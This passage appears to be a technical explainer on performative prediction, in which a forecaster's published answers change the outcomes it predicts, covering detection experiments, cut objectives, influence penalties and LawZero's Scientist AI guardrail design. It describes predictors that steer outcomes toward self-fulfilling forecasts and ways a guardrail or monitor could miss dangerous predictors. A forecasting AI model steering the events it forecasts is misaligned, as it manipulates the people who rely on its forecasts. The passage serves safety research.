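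Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on records from a fashion website that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position affected clicks on men's clothing but had no detectable effect on clicks on women's clothing. Even with samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect in the men's data only 52% of the time, because the effect was tiny and clicks were rare. A position on a page is not a forecast, so this result is better evidence of the test's sensitivity than of how much forecasts influence people.

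The test can also miss effects that cancel out across groups. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate when the likely effects are too small to detect with an affordable or ethical experiment and no other method is suitable.

Withholding predictions is hard when other software depends on them. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, address this problem for a search engine in which many classifiers feed into one another. They leave the predictor on, add a little random noise to each prediction it deploys, and check whether its later predictions depend on that noise. The noise is unrelated to everything else, so any dependence must come from feedback. The method works without advance knowledge of how the feedback travels.

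The noise must be small enough not to disrupt the service, which limits the precision of the estimate. If the film forecaster randomly added or subtracted 0.05 from each of 10,000 honest forecasts, the estimated slope of the response function would have a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish the film's slope of 0.8 from zero, but not from 0.7.

Wager and colleagues tested their method on a model in use at the search engine, but they added artificial feedback by applying about half a dozen rules to historical data. The method recovered the general shape of this feedback. It can't determine the feedback's overall level compared with publishing nothing, so they set the average to zero. To use the method for an influence penalty, a designer would still need withheld episodes or another way to estimate the baseline.

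### Learning from past predictions

Experiments are expensive, so designers want to learn the response function from ordinary records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to predict the outcome from a person's characteristics and the prediction they received. If this model learns the true effect of predictions, designers can use it to estimate a new predictor's effects before deploying it.

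The records are usually not enough to estimate a prediction's effect, because most predictors give the same prediction to people with the same characteristics. If every applicant with a certain financial history got the same credit score, we can't tell from the records how those applicants would have fared with a different score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that in this situation the effect of the prediction can't be separated from the effect of the characteristics without further assumptions.

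They identify three exceptions:

- The predictor includes some randomness, so similar people receive different predictions.
- The predictor is more complex than the direct relationship between characteristics and outcomes. If income affects repayment in a straight line but the credit score depends on income squared, any curve in repayment must come from the score.
- The predictor gives only a few distinct outputs, such as "approve" and "reject". Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in their outcomes reveals the effect of the decision.

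The last two also require the effects of the prediction and of the characteristics to add together. This assumption fails if, for example, a low credit score harms poor applicants more than rich ones.

In simulations based on census data, when any one of the exceptions held, the second model predicted outcomes under a new predictor about as accurately as a model trained on data from that predictor. Even a little randomness was enough. When none held, including past predictions made the second model worse than leaving them out.

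The analysis assumes that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else. This would fail if a forecast for one film led cinemas to give it screens that would have gone to another. Deliberate randomness may also be unacceptable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that in lending it would mean assigning interest rates at random, which regulations do not allow. A designer can at least record every prediction, since this approach depends on having those records.

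### Average and individual influence

Suppose a film has a 0.6 chance of being a hit whether or not the forecaster publishes. The forecast may change nothing, or it may turn two-thirds of would-be hits into flops and every would-be flop into a hit. The second case changes the outcome for 80% of films but leaves the hit rate at 0.6. A randomized experiment cannot distinguish the two cases, because nobody can observe the same film both with and without a forecast.

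In general, if publication moves the chance from q₀ to q, the share of outcomes it changes lies between

|q − q₀| and min(q + q₀, 2 − q − q₀)

For the forecast of 1, which raises the film's chance of being a hit to 0.92, the share is between 32% and 48%. If we assume the forecast never turns a would-be hit into a flop, the share is exactly 32%, but we can't confirm that assumption from the experiment.

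Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) prove the general point in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* with two models of a treatment that lowers the chance of an outcome from two-thirds to one-third. The models give the same results in every possible experiment, but the treatment changes the outcome for everybody in one model and for only a third of people in the other.

The Brier loss and an influence penalty that compares probabilities both avoid this problem, because they depend only on probabilities. But performative power and impact incentives depend on how individual outcomes change. Carey notes that estimating the strength of such incentives requires comparing outcomes under incompatible conditions, and suggests adding assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test.

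### When a cut needs more than an experiment

The cut objective can run into the same problem when designers want to keep some of an output's effects and remove others. Avin and colleagues show that experiments fail to identify the effect along the kept paths if and only if a kept path and a removed path follow the same route from the action to some variable before they split. They call this variable a "recanting witness" because it has to respond as though the action happened for one path and as though it did not for the other.

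Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it affects survival both directly, which the researchers want to count, and through antibiotics, which they don't. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers can remove the whole route by removing AZT's effect on headaches.

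A pure forecaster is like the painkiller case because the cut removes everything readers do in response to the forecast, so no variable has to behave in two ways.

But suppose a designer wants to reward the film forecaster for helping cinemas book enough screens, and not for making the film look popular. Extra screens have both effects. The designer now has to estimate how well the film would do with the number of screens cinemas book after reading the forecast, if it looked as popular as it would have with the number they would have booked otherwise. An experimenter could set the number of screens and the film's apparent popularity separately, but would still need to know how the two numbers of screens are related for the same film, and no experiment can observe both.

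*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal paths so that future randomized trials can test them. For instance, researchers could show a forecast to cinemas but hide it from the public. This would separate the forecast's effect on cinemas from its direct effect on audiences, but it would not separate the two effects of the extra screens. The paper finds that the link between its approach and the older one no longer holds when there is a recanting witness.

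Systems that act repeatedly almost always have this problem. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments cannot identify their objective for effects that last more than one step. For example, a recommender that earns a user's loyalty gets more visits. Those visits are a legitimate benefit, but they also give the recommender more chances to change the user's tastes.

### What can replace an experiment

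Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception, because the effects along different paths add up. Simulation is another option, because a programmer can run the same simulated user through both conditions with the same random events, but the result is only as accurate as the simulation. In the recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, calculating the objective this way added less than 15% to training time.

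For real users, a designer also has to infer tastes from behavior, as Carroll and colleagues did with simulated users. This works only if the assumed connection between tastes and choices is correct.

Carey considers getting the causal information from the AI system itself. To make a recommender ignore its effect on users' tastes, designers need either the system's own model of that effect or an estimate of how tastes would develop naturally. There is a theoretical argument that a system that performs well under many interventions must have learned the causal structure of its surroundings. But that knowledge may be spread over millions of weights and hard to extract, and it does not necessarily include what the same person would have done under two incompatible conditions.

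Past experiments can sometimes replace new ones. *Just Trial Once* (2025) reuses a trial of one model to evaluate later models. The method assumes, among other things, that people who get a neutral output, such as no alert, act as they would if there were no model. Researchers can partly check this by comparing people who received no alert with similar people in the trial's control group. The assumption would fail for drivers who take the absence of a traffic alert to mean that the road is clear.

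*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) calculates a range for a new model's effect when it is right where previously tested models were wrong. It infers the likely direction of the effect from whether each prediction is correct. Its checks use averages, so they can miss individuals for whom a better prediction leads to a worse result.

Without an experiment, estimates of what would have happened had the prediction not been shown depend on strong assumptions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) considers checking predictions of patients' risk under a given course of treatment against the outcomes of patients who happened to follow it. This check assumes that similar patients could have received either treatment, and that no unrecorded difference explains which treatment patients received. The study's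 data supported neither assumption.

Even with randomization, an experiment can misstate the effect of predictions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) shows how an experiment's design can cause this by changing how judges respond to predictions. For instance, a judge who sees risk scores in most cases might apply what they learned from the scores to cases without them. To account for sampling error, *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) develops confidence intervals that remain valid when predictions change the data. A designer could use these intervals to avoid treating a noisy estimate of influence as exact.

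### Events that happen once

An election or a bank run happens only once, so we can't withhold the forecast from 100 copies of it. The cut objective can still work if the forecaster covers many different events and withholds its forecasts for a random few. Each withheld forecast is scored against the event's one outcome, so nobody needs to know the event's true probability or find another event like it. The forecaster can then learn from elections, films and bank runs together, although a few scores aren't enough to tell whether it predicts any one kind of event well.

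An influence penalty is much harder to apply. After publication, the event happens or it does not, and the designer sees neither its chance nor what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the designer somehow knows that the film's unshown chance was exactly 0.6 and uses the squared difference between that number and the single outcome, (y − 0.6)², as the penalty. If publication raises the film's chance to q, the average penalty is

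q(1 − q) + (q − 0.6)² = 0.36 − 0.2q

This falls as q rises. An honest forecast incurs an average penalty of 0.24, and a forecast of 1, which raises the chance to 0.92, incurs only 0.176. The penalty would reward the steering it was meant to prevent, because it counts the outcome's ordinary unpredictability as influence, and steering makes the outcome more predictable.

To avoid this, the designer has to estimate the change in probability from similar events, which may be few, or from a model of how people respond.

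Some forecasts cannot be withheld. A government would not hide a credible warning of a dam failure to collect training data, and a bank-run forecast may already have leaked. In these cases, the cut objective also needs a model, but only to estimate the event's probability without the forecast. A penalty needs a model of how people would respond to every warning the system might give, including warnings nobody has issued before.

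## Combining the two: no influence on training, limits on what is published

A designer can use both remedies at once, scoring the forecaster on the unshown outcome and also penalizing its influence:

minimize E[ ℓ(p, Y₀) ] + λ · I(p)

In the film example, this doesn't make the forecast less accurate. The honest forecast of 0.6 has the lowest loss against the outcome when the forecast isn't shown, and it leaves the film's chances unchanged, so it is the best forecast at any weight.

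On the road that drivers avoid, the honest forecast does have an effect. With a squared penalty, the best forecast is

p = (0.6 + 0.1λ) / (1 + 0.25λ)

At λ = 4 the forecaster publishes 0.5, and the chance of congestion becomes 0.55. The published number matches neither this chance nor the 0.6 chance without a forecast. As the weight grows, the forecast falls toward 0.4, as it does when the designer adds a heavy penalty to the ordinary loss.

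The combination does have an advantage over a penalty alone, because the best forecast never has more measured influence than it would under the cut objective, whatever the penalty's weight. The unshown chance already has the lowest possible loss under the cut objective, so the forecaster can gain from publishing another number only if that number has less measured influence. A light penalty on the ordinary loss gives no such guarantee, as the company example showed.

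But the penalty also brings back an incentive to hold the outcome at its baseline. For example, an award nomination raises the film's unshown chance to 0.7, while the designer's baseline is still 0.6. With λ = 1 and a squared penalty, the combined objective produces a forecast of about 0.65, which lowers the film's chance to 0.66. The designer also has to estimate the response function, which the cut objective did not require.

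These problems arise because the limit on influence is part of the objective. A designer could instead train the forecaster without a penalty and decide afterward which forecasts to publish.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Scientist AI, designed by a team at the nonprofit LawZero led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes this approach. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a way to get honest predictions from a system with no goals of its own. The design separates a predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a "scaffold", the surrounding code that determines what to publish.

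*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives requirements and a safety argument, but no results from a trained system. The predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from some starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. Outcomes that the predictor's own answers cause never enter that dataset during training.

The paper calls such training "consequence-invariant". Developers may not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of what its published answers lead to, or what anyone expects or hopes they will lead to. For selection by score, which brought out the hidden incentive in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, developers may use only measures computed from the fixed data.

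LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A player scored only on predictions about past matches would gain nothing by throwing a game.

Formally, the requirement is a symmetry. Suppose we relabel future events without changing the past or any of the starting probabilities. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabeled counterpart alike.

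In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. The chance of an upward move equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between one-quarter and three-quarters. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor could steer the number toward 5 and still forecast accurately. To do so from any starting point, it would have to favor upward moves at both 3 and −3. A predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down cannot do this, because if it favors upward moves at 3, it must favor downward moves at −3.

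It can still steer toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. So the protection depends on which symmetries exist. The paper also acknowledges that consequence-invariance is hard to verify from a system's behavior. It requires the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor, since an imperfect predictor will make uneven errors.

### Asking what each forecast would do

The predictor still has to model the effects of forecasts. The design treats a published forecast as an intervention, a value set from outside. The predictor must be able to estimate the chance of congestion if the system publishes 0.6, without treating that 0.6 as evidence about earlier traffic. In the road example, the correct estimate is 0.5, compared with 0.6 if the system publishes nothing. When training uses such imagined effects, no learning signal may pass back through the published forecast into the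 predictor.

Unlike the cut objective, Scientist AI needs the whole response function, so it faces much of the estimation problem that makes influence penalties difficult to use. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests creating small artificial cases in which forecasts change outcomes and including the results in the training data. It also assumes that the causes at work in the future are the same as those in the past. This approach would help with familiar reactions, but it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of how people would respond to an unprecedented warning. The paper calls evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

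### A guardrail that withholds answers

Before publishing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor as a guardrail. Let h(q) be the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system publishes q, and h(∅) the chance if it publishes nothing. The guardrail calculates

excess risk = max( 0, logit h(q) − logit h(∅) )

where logit h = ln( h / (1 − h) ), also called the log-odds. If the excess reaches a threshold α, the system returns "no prediction" instead of the answer.

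Suppose publishing a forecast would raise the chance of a bank run from 0.1 to 0.4. The excess in log-odds is ln 6, or about 1.79. A rise from one in a million to six in a million gives almost the same excess, although the probability increases far less. Measuring risk in log-odds therefore makes the guardrail sensitive to rare disasters.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause one of the specified harms, so the system withholds it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) earlier considered a related guardrail in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* That guardrail uses an upper bound, calculated while the system is running, on the probability of violating a safety rule.

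Like an influence penalty with a stepwise baseline, the guardrail compares publishing an answer with withholding it. But it counts only increases in harms that the designers specified. If congestion is the specified harm, a road forecast of 0.6 has no excess risk, because publishing it makes a jam less likely. The guardrail lets the warning through unchanged, whereas an influence penalty would push it toward 0.4.

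The threshold also isn't used in training. A stricter threshold leads to fewer answers but doesn't change the predictor's estimates. Because training doesn't penalize influence, it doesn't reward the predictor for making its influence look smaller.

In return, designers have to specify which outcomes are harmful, which supporters of the cut objective hoped to avoid. The guardrail does not protect against any harm the designers leave out.

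Withholding an answer must also be safe. If a service that usually publishes bank forecasts suddenly returns "no prediction", depositors may treat the silence as a warning. Publishing an alarming forecast might then be only slightly riskier than silence, so the guardrail could allow it even though both are dangerous. The paper assumes that withholding is the cautious option and says that other cases need separate analysis.

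Small risks can also add up. Suppose α is 0.1 and each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.05. The guardrail allows every answer, but if the effects add, the chance of disaster rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. The paper therefore sets another limit, A_safe, on the excess risk of the whole deployment compared with never answering. The threshold for individual answers does not guarantee that the total stays below this limit, so designers have to check or assume that it does.

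### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

The guardrail depends on the predictor's estimates, so a predictor that consistently underestimates harm could defeat it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines a predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than A_safe. At any point in training,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

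We group predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band. If R_shell is at most one in a billion and C_bad is at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

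These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can directly calculate either factor. The inequality follows from the definitions by simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether the factors are small.

The case for a small C_bad is that consequence-invariant training contains no signal favoring predictors that cause harm. Training could still favor them by accident if some feature that lowers the loss accompanies dangerous errors.

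The case for a small R_shell is that many serious harms require a long series of coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot can gradually damage the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 errors would be 10^−20,000.

The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, and this calculation shows why assuming it would be risky. One mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of flattery is harmless, could produce thousands of the errors together. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to the share with that one belief. The paper accepts that the argument weakens when dangerous errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary easily without changing their loss. The argument also applies poorly to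 harms that a single ordinary mistake could cause, such as a bank run set off by one forecast.

Researchers could test the assumption by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it.

Even a small bound would leave other risks. The paper measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, so the guardrail and the definition of a dangerous predictor could both miss a hazard that is absent from the data. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or interactions between several predictors.

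### Choosing among fixed points

The scaffold still has to choose a number to publish, and under the design that number should be a fixed point. If there are several fixed points, it must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit. One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of harm.

In the bank example, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and this rule selects 0.1, which leaves the bank safest. The rule steers the outcome, but people chose its purpose and can inspect it.

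Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could instead choose a forecast without considering its consequences, for example by picking the least committal one. If that means the forecast closest to one-half, the system would publish 0.6. This avoids favoring an outcome, but it makes a bank run six times as likely as it needs to be.

If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can publish a forecast that comes close to being one. In the stylized Covid-19 example, the smallest possible error is one-half, which the system achieves by publishing exactly 0.5. Officials then do nothing, and the outbreak happens. If the forecast is just above 0.5, the error is almost the same, but officials act and prevent the outbreak. A rule based only on accuracy would still publish 0.5, so the designer would need another rule that considers harm when forecasts have nearly equal error.

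### Publishing a range instead of choosing

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes avoiding the choice by publishing a set of probabilities. Heitzig accepts that a forecast has influence, since people consult forecasters in order to act on what they learn, but worries that a capable system could exploit its freedom to choose among several self-consistent answers. Heitzig also rejects the question behind the cut objective, which is about a world where nobody reads the answer, because anyone who has read the answer is no longer in that world.

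Let C be the published set and f(C) the event's chance after people read it. Readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, C′. Heitzig therefore requires that

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The set must contain exactly the values that the readings of the answer would bring about. The empty set counts as a reading and represents getting no answer, so the chance without a forecast is always included.

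Several sets may meet this condition, but there is always a smallest one. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem because enlarging C can only add possible reactions. To find the smallest set, we start with the chance when there is no forecast, add the reactions to every part of the set so far, and repeat, including any limits that the values approach.

Heitzig also considers a version that publishes only intervals. If we apply it to the earlier examples, and assume that people react to an interval as they would to its midpoint, we get these answers:

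| Question | Value with no forecast | Fixed points | Smallest self-consistent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film's chance of being a hit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of congestion | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Company's profit | 6 | 10.5 | 6 to 10.5 |
| Chance of a bank run | 0.7 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

For the company, the interval runs from the cut objective's answer to the fixed point. Heitzig proves that an interval for a probability always runs this way if the response is continuous, never falls as the forecast rises, and, when the forecast is an interval, stays within the range of responses to the individual values in it. In the bank example, the interval runs from the starting chance of 0.7 up to 0.9, so it excludes the safest fixed point, 0.1. The rule does not favor better outcomes, even when one of the possible outcomes is a disaster.

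A variant includes every self-consistent single forecast. In Heitzig's example, a start-up's founder reacts to the forecast of its success. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the chance of success with no forecast is 0.4. The smallest set excludes the optimistic values, 0.8 and 0.9, while the variant gives the full range from 0.1 to 0.9. Designers still have to choose between a narrower answer and a more even-handed one, but they can do so before anyone asks a question.

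For Scientist AI, the proposal offers a way to handle multiple fixed points without giving the predictor any choice. It could also make the guardrail more cautious, by withholding an answer if the upper end of the estimated range of harm is too high. But a range can be too wide to be useful, and readers who need one number will have to choose it themselves. The predictor also has to estimate how people would react to every set it could publish, although they only react to the one it does publish. Heitzig leaves open how to learn the other reactions.

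### Who checks the predictor

In Scientist AI, the same predictor supplies the answer and estimates the harm from publishing it. If its model of how depositors react to news is inaccurate, its forecast of a bank run and its estimate of the forecast's effect may both be wrong, and the guardrail will not catch the error.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, would supplement the predictor with partly independent controls, including other supervisory models, conventional software checks and human review. These controls help only to the extent that they don't share the predictor's mistakes.

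Comparing published and withheld answers would be a more direct check, but detecting rare harms requires large samples. An auditor would need about 23,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that publication doubles a one-in-a-thousand risk. The auditor would also have to publish some answers that the guardrail would block, or the comparison would only cover answers the guardrail allows.

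Acting on the results is also awkward. The developers could lower the guardrail's threshold without affecting training, but replacing the predictor with whichever version had caused less harm would mean selecting predictors by their consequences, which the design forbids during training.

### When the effects become training data

The ban on learning from consequences applies within a single training run. Developers may record what happens after the system publishes its answers and include those records in the next predictor's training data.

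Records of published forecasts can improve the next predictor's estimates. If the records show that drivers saw a forecast of a 0.6 chance of congestion and that jams followed half the time, the next predictor can learn how drivers respond. If the records omit the forecast, it may estimate a 0.5 chance of congestion even when no forecast is published. Developers therefore need to record what the system published and who could see it.

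Even with complete records, a feedback loop remains, because a predictor can change people's habits and the next predictor then learns from data that reflects those habits. No single training run rewards a predictor for making later data easier to predict. But if developers compare successive systems and continue with the designs whose successors predict best, they may favor designs that make the world more predictable. The paper's safety argument covers training on one fixed dataset, so it does not rule out this selection across generations.
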